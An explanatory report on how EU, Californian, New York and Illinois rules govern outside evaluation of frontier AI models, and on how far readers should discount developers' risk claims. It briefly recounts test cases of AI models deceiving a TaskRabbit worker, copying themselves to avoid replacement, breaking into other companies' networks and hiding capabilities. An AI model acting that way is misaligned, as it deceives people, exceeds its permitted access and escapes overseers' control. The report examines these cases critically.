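This chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists literature reviews among eight example methods for gathering information that is not about one particular model, along with web searches, forecasts, expert interviews and others. A company can therefore skip the literature review, and the code sets no specific standard for companies that do one. Model tests, however, must be valid and reproducible. Anka Reuel, one of the code's drafters, is the second author of the Cohere-led review of biological risk, which did not describe its literature search.

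Outside evaluators must test a model unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is no riskier than another that the company has already shown to be safe or that was on sale before the code appeared. The newer model must score no higher on up-to-date tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This exception could become a loophole when tests are saturated, but the company must also have no other reasonable grounds to think the newer model is riskier.

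The second exception is for companies that look early for a qualified evaluator but fail to find one, for example after an open call lasting 20 business days. They may go ahead without an outside test, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators also need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test discussed earlier, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It had already narrowed its assessment to fit the schedule.

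Under the code, a developer may not retaliate against outsiders for testing a model after its release and publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules. It also normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the code preserves commercial confidentiality, so it might not have prevented redactions like those in METR's November report.

The code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or gives misleading information in response to a formal request.

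### California's SB 53

California's law applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

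The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used none could presumably comply by saying so. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits.

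Developers send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. METR and Anthropic disagreed in November about this kind of use, and Californians could not settle the disagreement by reading what the law makes companies publish.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, excluding risk from information that people could find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". This writes into law the comparison with the internet that researchers use to measure uplift. But a model might help an attacker by assembling scattered public facts into a workable plan, and a developer could argue that the exclusion applies because the attacker could have found all of those facts anyway.

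The law's most useful provision for readers of risk reports is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post or a letter to legislators. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. However, statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to the same committee, the legislature added this exemption in September 2025, when it also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

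Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be a hard case, because the private version of its report was less definite. A prosecutor could argue that the public statement misled readers about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own policy. Anthropic could answer that it had published its honest best estimate, and the exemption would probably protect the company.

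Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company that redacts a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, so investigators could later compare the two. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. But the penalty is small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU's maximum is at least 3%.

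### New York, Illinois and the White House

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report or making false statements, and up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act doesn't require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

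From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company substantially complies with the act and assesses the company's internal controls, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send both to the state. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

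In the White House Accord, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but faces no penalty under it.

### Who counts as independent?

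| Rule | Meaning of independence | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control when reaching conclusions | The developer chooses and must explain why; the code doesn't specify who pays |
| California SB 53 | No definition of a third-party evaluator | The developer decides whether to use one |
| California AB 1405 | State standards for registered auditors; a draft from March 2026 banned conflicts of interest | It sets up a registry and does not assign auditors |
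| Illinois SB 315 | Free from financial conflicts, with proven expertise in the safety of advanced models | The developer hires the auditor |
| White House Accord | No reported definition | The developer decides |

New York has no entry because it requires no audit. California enacted AB 1405 in September 2026, and CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors. An early version set minimum standards for audits under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the enacted law has the same purpose, it will do little to reduce catastrophic risk at first, because SB 53 requires no audit.

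California passed a companion law, SB 813, at the same time, and it takes effect on 1 January. According to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, it sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which must remain independent of the companies they assess.

The consulting firm Accenture would be a good test of these definitions. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with access similar to employees'. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. A firm of Accenture's size could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, which is the EU code's main criterion. It would have more trouble claiming to be free from financial conflicts, as Illinois will require, because it gains if businesses trust Anthropic's products.

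METR would probably do better under both definitions because it refuses developers' fees. NPR quotes it as admitting that free use of developers' models helps to "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them, but under the EU code, developers should give independent evaluators free access after a model's release, so such access evidently doesn't disqualify evaluators as independent. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Neither definition clearly covers such relationships, although the EU code calls for suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

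None of these rules assigns an evaluator to a developer or pays evaluators from a common pool, two of the changes researchers made for pollution auditors in Gujarat. An Illinois auditor could meet every condition when it is hired and still hope the same developer will rehire it next year.

### What no rule requires

No rule specifically requires a developer to disclose how it searched the literature. The EU code comes closest, requiring a company to describe how it identified the risks and provide "any information relevant to understanding" its analysis. The AI Office could reasonably use that requirement to ask for search terms and dates, but the public could not. In California, the company only has to publish summaries.

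The rules do more about omitted evidence, at least for a developer's own tests. A company that follows the EU code cannot give the AI Office four good results and leave out six relevant bad ones. But it can leave all ten out of the public summary, and it has no explicit duty to list outside studies it found and decided not to use. An omission could break California's law if it made a published statement materially misleading, but nobody could enforce the law without first discovering the omission.

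Developers also have no general duty to disclose that they paid for an outside review. The EU code comes closest again by requiring companies to tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave their official evaluators, but that wouldn't cover a literature review by academics. Anthropic's funding of the AI welfare review is public because the reviewers thanked the company in their acknowledgements. California's ban on misleading statements applies to what developers say, so a company that paid for a slanted review but never repeated its conclusions would probably not have broken it.

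### The argument over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits say that publishing a safety plan doesn't prove that a company follows it. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. Evaluators told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

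No law in the United States requires third parties to test AI models. Illinois had passed a law on compliance audits, however, before NPR reported that no law requires third-party evaluations. In Europe, the AI Act doesn't directly require outside evaluations either, but companies that follow the code commit to arranging them.

Developers have mostly supported disclosure rules and offered audits voluntarily. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws' common approach as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic defends its redactions by saying that details of its methods could help competitors go faster, which is also an argument against letting more outsiders see those details. Illinois partly addresses this concern by allowing redactions in the published audit.

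A more practical objection is that there are too few auditors. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. A strict ban on past ties could therefore leave nobody qualified to do the audits. California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 to require audits so that the industry could grow. Illinois has given the industry until 2028, but a legal requirement may itself persuade more people to become auditors.

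Evaluators and AI companies also admit that their tests can't reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world, so an official audit could give the public false confidence. This objection applies equally to developers' own reports, because tests too weak to support an auditor's verdict are also too weak to support a company's claim that the risk is low.

The Illinois audit's main weakness is its focus on compliance. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a staff survey before each launch. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the survey and kept proper records, even if the answers could not show that the risk was very low. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees had this flaw, which METR found by asking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Illinois could ask its auditors to do the same.

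## How far should a reader discount a developer's conclusion, and in which direction?

Critics of AI developers disagree about the direction of the developers' bias. Some think developers play down the danger of their models to release them and avoid regulation. Others think developers exaggerate it to make their technology look powerful or to steer lawmakers. When a developer rates a model's risk "low", the first group would assume the true risk is higher, and the second would assume it is even lower. A reader therefore has to choose between these views before correcting for bias.

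### The case that developers understate risk

A developer that judges its own model safe can sell it sooner and put off expensive precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she says independent assessments would serve the public better.

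Anthropic's August 2026 risk report fits this account. Its public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research was firmer than the private version, and the opposite finding would have given the company new duties.

Most large AI developers don't seem to talk much about danger. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that four of the 13 AI developers in the top 100 (31%) acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities, as did three of 25 suppliers of AI infrastructure (12%). If AI companies commonly advertised by warning about their own products, more than four of the 13 developers would presumably do it. But the sample is tiny, and the other nine may have said nothing because they thought the danger was remote.

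Companies can also oppose regulation with arguments that don't involve danger. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. The articles appeared around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers found 249 instances of capture, most often accompanied by arguments that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, or harms the national interest.

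This is only weak evidence about risk reviews. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and an executive could sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that a particular law is bad.

### The case that developers exaggerate it

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives meeting in New York decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to possible future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

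Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He writes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' language about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

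This sequence doesn't show that the companies caused or planned the change, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that they agreed on it in a secret meeting. AI systems also became much more capable between 2021 and 2023. If the companies hoped that talk of catastrophe would keep regulators away, the talk partly backfired, since the EU's code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois now impose duties on them specifically because of catastrophic risk.

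Others think the warnings are mainly meant as advertising. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that they are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the best-documented example. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model had persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television as proof that AI could manipulate people.

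OpenAI's system card left out how much the researchers had done. According to transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, the researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person through TaskRabbit. They gave it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and passed on its messages. When the model lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas and that the worker could. GPT-4 did make up the eyesight problem, so the story isn't false, but readers would have thought the model far more independent than it was.

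The essay in Quanta Magazine suggests advertising as a possible motive but contains no evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended. A writer summarizing a long test in a paragraph might have left out the same details through carelessness.

### Replies to the advertising theory

It's hard to explain all such warnings as marketing, because people with nothing to sell have given similar ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and that he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over the priority given to safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a joint letter.

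Sincere people can still be wrong, and they may be relying on the developers' own documents. Hinton has told audiences that a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. When the Quanta writer asked about this, Hinton cited a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The writer traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whose researchers had told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and had spelled out how it might copy itself. Hinton's departure from Google makes his motives more credible, but it is not evidence for this story.

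A developer can also lose money by raising alarm about its own model. Anthropic held back its Mythos models from wide sale for months, which limited what it could earn from them. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed to early independent tests suggesting that Mythos might be little more than Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. He concluded that people should for now "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies".

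Later evidence counts against his reading of Mythos. thezvi writes that even the publicly released models support a case for a sudden jump at Mythos, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Those break-ins affected real organisations, though they don't show that a model wants anything. A company inventing dangers for publicity would be unlikely to choose one that exposed it to lawsuits.

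### Different claims, different directions

Both groups of critics have good examples because developers make several kinds of claim, and which answer is profitable depends on the kind. In an example from Kayser-Bril's article, Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, and their experts argued in early 2026 that the evidence against the companies was too weak. Technology companies were using the tobacco industry's defence about a present harm while AI executives warned of future ones.

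Both leanings can appear in one document. In November 2025 the researcher Hjalmar Wijk criticised the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in a thread that the LessWrong user wunan shared. Anthropic had reported that the staff who used the model most gave a median estimate of a twofold speedup in their work, and a mean of more than threefold. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. He also thought that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. In his view, the company had probably overstated the model's usefulness and been too relaxed about the consequences.

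| Kind of claim | What the developer stands to gain | Likely lean | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model already in use, or about to launch, is safe enough | Sales, and freedom from its own stricter safeguards | Reassurance | Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| A product is harming users now | Lower damages and fewer rules | Reassurance | Meta's and YouTube's experts in court |
| A model did something startling in a test | Attention, and a reputation for powerful technology | Alarm | OpenAI's TaskRabbit story |
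| Future models will be dangerous | Government work, and influence over policy | Alarm | Contracts to forecast risks for the US Department of Defense |
| AI makes the developer's own staff faster | Investors' interest, but also regulators' | Unclear | Anthropic's staff surveys |

The fourth example, from the same AI Now Institute page as Khlaaf's remarks, concerns the contracts under which AI companies were due to provide the department with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about their own technology. A company that sells risk forecasts has some reason to find danger, even if it also wants to sell the model.

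Most of the risk reports outsiders have examined belong in the first row, because the developer concluded that the risk from particular models was low. A reader should normally expect those conclusions to be too reassuring. It is more reasonable to suspect overstated risk in a vivid anecdote from a system card or an executive's prediction about models nobody has built yet.

### Putting numbers on the discount

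Likelihood ratios can show how large the discount should be. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's risk is high. A candid reviewer, who makes honest mistakes, would call the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 30% of the time when it is high. A reviewer who leans towards reassurance would call it "low" 99% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it is high.

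Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have high risk and 800 low risk. The candid reviewer would call 760 of the low-risk models and 60 of the high-risk ones "low". A "low" verdict from this reviewer therefore cuts the chance of high risk from 20% to about 7% (60 of 820). The tilted reviewer would give the same verdict to 792 low-risk and 160 high-risk models, which cuts the chance only to about 17% (160 of 952).

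If the tilted reviewer says "high", however, the reader should be very worried. That reviewer would rate only 48 of the 1,000 models "high", and 40 of those are dangerous, so the chance that the model is dangerous is about 83%. If the candid reviewer said "high", the chance would be 78%.

The bottom two rows of this table add a reviewer who leans towards alarm and a case where the reader thinks the two leanings are equally likely.

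| Reviewer | Says "low" when risk is low | Says "low" when risk is high | Chance of high risk after "low" | Chance of high risk after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 95% | 30% | 7% | 78% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 99% | 80% | 17% | 83% |
| Leans towards alarm | 40% | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Leans one way or the other, equally likely | 69.5% | 42.5% | 13% | 32% |

A reader who doesn't know which way the reviewer leans learns little from either verdict. A reader who does know will find at least one of the two verdicts highly informative, so it's worth asking what a developer would gain from each verdict.

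The size of the discount depends mostly on how often the reviewer says "low" when the risk is high. Dishonesty could raise that rate to 80%, but so could poor tests. An honest company whose tests miss four out of five dangerous models would deserve the same discount as a biased reviewer with the same error rate, so defending the integrity of its staff doesn't justify a smaller one.

Repeated "low" verdicts from the tilted reviewer don't add much evidence either. One "low" from the candid reviewer is about 3.2 times as probable when the risk is low as when it is high, but one from the tilted reviewer is only 1.24 times as probable. Even if four "low" verdicts from the tilted reviewer were independent, together they would be only about 2.3 times as probable, which is weaker evidence than a single "low" from the candid reviewer. Successive reports from one developer usually share methods and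 authors, so they aren't independent, and four of them should change a reader's estimate by less than that.

### When an admission counts for more

An admission against interest, a statement that hurts the person who makes it, carries extra weight because the usual innocent and self-serving reasons for making it are missing. In the example, the reviewer who leans towards reassurance raises a false alarm only 1% of the time, compared with 5% for the candid reviewer, so when the first reviewer says "high" there is probably a good reason.

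A developer's admission of high risk deserves special weight only if the developer would almost never make one without cause. The tilted reviewer keeps quiet about most real dangers, so its few "high" verdicts are informative only if false alarms are even rarer. If it raised false alarms 2% of the time instead of 1%, the chance of high risk after a "high" verdict would be 71%, lower than after the same verdict from the candid reviewer.

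Many admissions in developers' reports don't help a reader judge whether a model is safe. Among its limitations, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Those are real worries, but a careful developer could print the same warnings about any model, safe or dangerous. If it would print them either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader learns nothing about this model from them.

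Anthropic's wording of its separate claims is more informative. It judged its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour generally and that it had failed to notice. Few readers would have objected if Anthropic had used "likely" for both.

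An admission can also benefit the person making it. *No news is good news*, a paper on company disclosure, describes managers who announce bad news early to avoid the cost of being sued for hiding it. A developer may likewise admit a small problem because an outside reviewer was about to find it, or because candour on minor points makes its main conclusion more believable. Readers should ask what would have happened if the developer had kept quiet.

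This reverses when the developer benefits from alarm. A warning is then expected, so in the table it raises the chance of high risk only from 20% to 28%, while a reassurance is surprising and lowers it to 3%. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates its models' powers to impress investors should therefore take its "low" ratings more seriously than other readers do, though critics who hold this view rarely accept that.

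The direction in which a reader expects a developer to be biased also affects how they take a correction. Anthropic, for example, privately admitted to METR that an experiment had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at acting unnoticed than it was. A reader who expects Anthropic to be reassuring would find this correction convenient and want to check it, while one who expects Anthropic to be alarming would be inclined to believe it, because the company was giving up one of its own frightening results.

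### What silence means

Developers also leave things out, and a well-known argument in economics supports assuming the worst when they do. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made it in 1981. They concluded that when a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers but says nothing, buyers should assume the seller is hiding something bad.

Suppose ten developers run the same safety test and each gets a different score, from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous). Before anyone publishes, the public assumes that each developer scored the average, 5.5. The developers who scored 1 to 5 therefore gain by publishing. The rest average 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 publish to avoid being taken for an 8. The remaining three average 9, so the developer with 8 publishes. The last two average 9.5, so the developer with 9 publishes too. Only the developer with 10 has not published, and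 the public can infer its score.

The argument requires that the public knows each developer has a result, that publishing costs nothing, and that readers can verify what is published. The first requirement often fails in AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a result is bad, and that developers publish every good result and hide every bad one. If every developer runs the test, a silent developer's result is certainly bad. If only half of them run it, the chance that a silent developer's model would do badly is 33%, because most silent developers have no result to report.

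Outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run, or even which models it has. Someone who didn't know about the unreleased models Anthropic trained in 2026 couldn't have concluded anything from their missing test scores.

Publishing makes companies accountable but can also give information to people who would use it to do harm, a tension that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the "transparency-security trade-off." Anthropic gave a related reason for redacting METR's November assessment. If developers always test, and withhold all their bad results and 60% of their good ones for reasons like these, the absence of a published result raises the chance of a bad result only from 20% to about 29%.

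A company may also keep quiet because it doesn't know its audience's preferences and so can't predict how people will react, a situation Bond and Zeng (2018) discuss in *Silence is Safest*. They mention a study that found restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those a little below the top did, to stand out from worse ones. Silence can come from the best performers as well as the worst. An AI company preparing to sell shares has an especially mixed audience, since rapid progress may please investors and frighten regulators.

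If courts reliably penalised companies for hiding bad news, a company that had said nothing would probably have nothing to hide. But *No news is good news* points out that if investors reward silence, companies with bad news can also earn that reward by staying silent. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is probably too small to make a large developer's silence reassuring.

Silence is most informative when the developer certainly has the information and could publish it easily and safely. A developer that reports a survey knows how many people gave each answer, and one that paid for a literature review knows it funded the work. Disclosing either fact would not help anyone build a weapon. Outside reviewers can make silence easier to interpret by disclosing that something is missing, as METR did in November.

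A suspicious omission should make a reader doubt whichever claim the missing information would have weakened. OpenAI could have described the researchers' part in the TaskRabbit test in a couple of sentences, which would have made GPT-4 look less dangerous. Readers should have concluded from that omission that the alarming story was weaker than it sounded.

### Which parts of a review deserve most weight

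A developer's interests affect some parts of a review more than others, so a reader shouldn't discount all of it equally. The parts are listed below in roughly descending order of weight.

| Part of the review | Why it ranks here | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as transcripts and full counts | Readers can reach their own conclusions from it | Whether the developer chose which data to publish |
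| Tests that outsiders can repeat | A false result is likely to be exposed | Whether outsiders can use the same model, with the same safeguards |
| Specific admissions against interest | The developer had a reason not to make them | Whether it would have said the same about any model |
| Summaries of evidence that readers can't see | The developer chose both the evidence and the wording | Whether an independent person saw the original |
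| The overall verdict | It is where the developer's interest and judgement have most influence | How much remains once the other parts have been counted |

Raw data is useful whether a developer overstates or understates the risk. The Quanta writer used transcripts to correct an alarming claim about GPT-4. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, used a published figure to question a reassuring view of Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. When Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure, every one he tried showed that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a typical researcher's total output.

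His reasoning depends on how far code can substitute for other work. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every result needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, with twice as much code. They could produce eight times as much useful code only if the other work had originally taken an eighth of their time or less, and then they would also produce eight times as many results.

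Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One commenter on his LessWrong post described a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. Much of Anthropic's extra code could be low-effort trials of that kind. Anthropic's threshold also concerns the company's rate of progress, which doesn't necessarily double when a researcher's output does. Kwa adds that his mathematics was checked by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and by no second human. Still, people could have this argument only because Anthropic had published a number rather than just the word "low".

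Repeatable tests rank slightly lower than raw data because outsiders can usually repeat them only on released models. According to Brinsa, METR studied test scores for unreleased models at Anthropic but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Those scores therefore deserve less weight than results from a model anyone can use, even though an independent organisation published the analysis. The released version may also have stronger safeguards than the one the developer tested, in which case failing to reproduce a dangerous result is only weak evidence against that result.

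When a developer summarises evidence that readers can't see, the summary deserves much more weight if an outsider has compared it with the original. But an accurate summary can still describe weak evidence, as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey, so readers should also ask whether the evidence could have revealed a problem. If nobody outside the company has seen the original, readers have no good way to tell whether the summary is accurate, and it deserves little more weight than the developer's conclusion alone.

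The developer's verdict comes last partly because it isn't new evidence. A reader who has already weighed the data, tests and admissions would count them twice by also moving towards the developer's conclusion. The verdict adds only what the developer knows but hasn't published, which readers have to take on trust. Newport's advice to discount almost everything AI companies claim is close to right for verdicts, but a reader who applied it to transcripts and code counts would have discarded the evidence that exposed the TaskRabbit story.

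A change in a developer's risk rating can be more informative than the rating itself. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Outsiders don't know exactly what level of risk the company means by either phrase, but it had a commercial reason to keep the lower rating.
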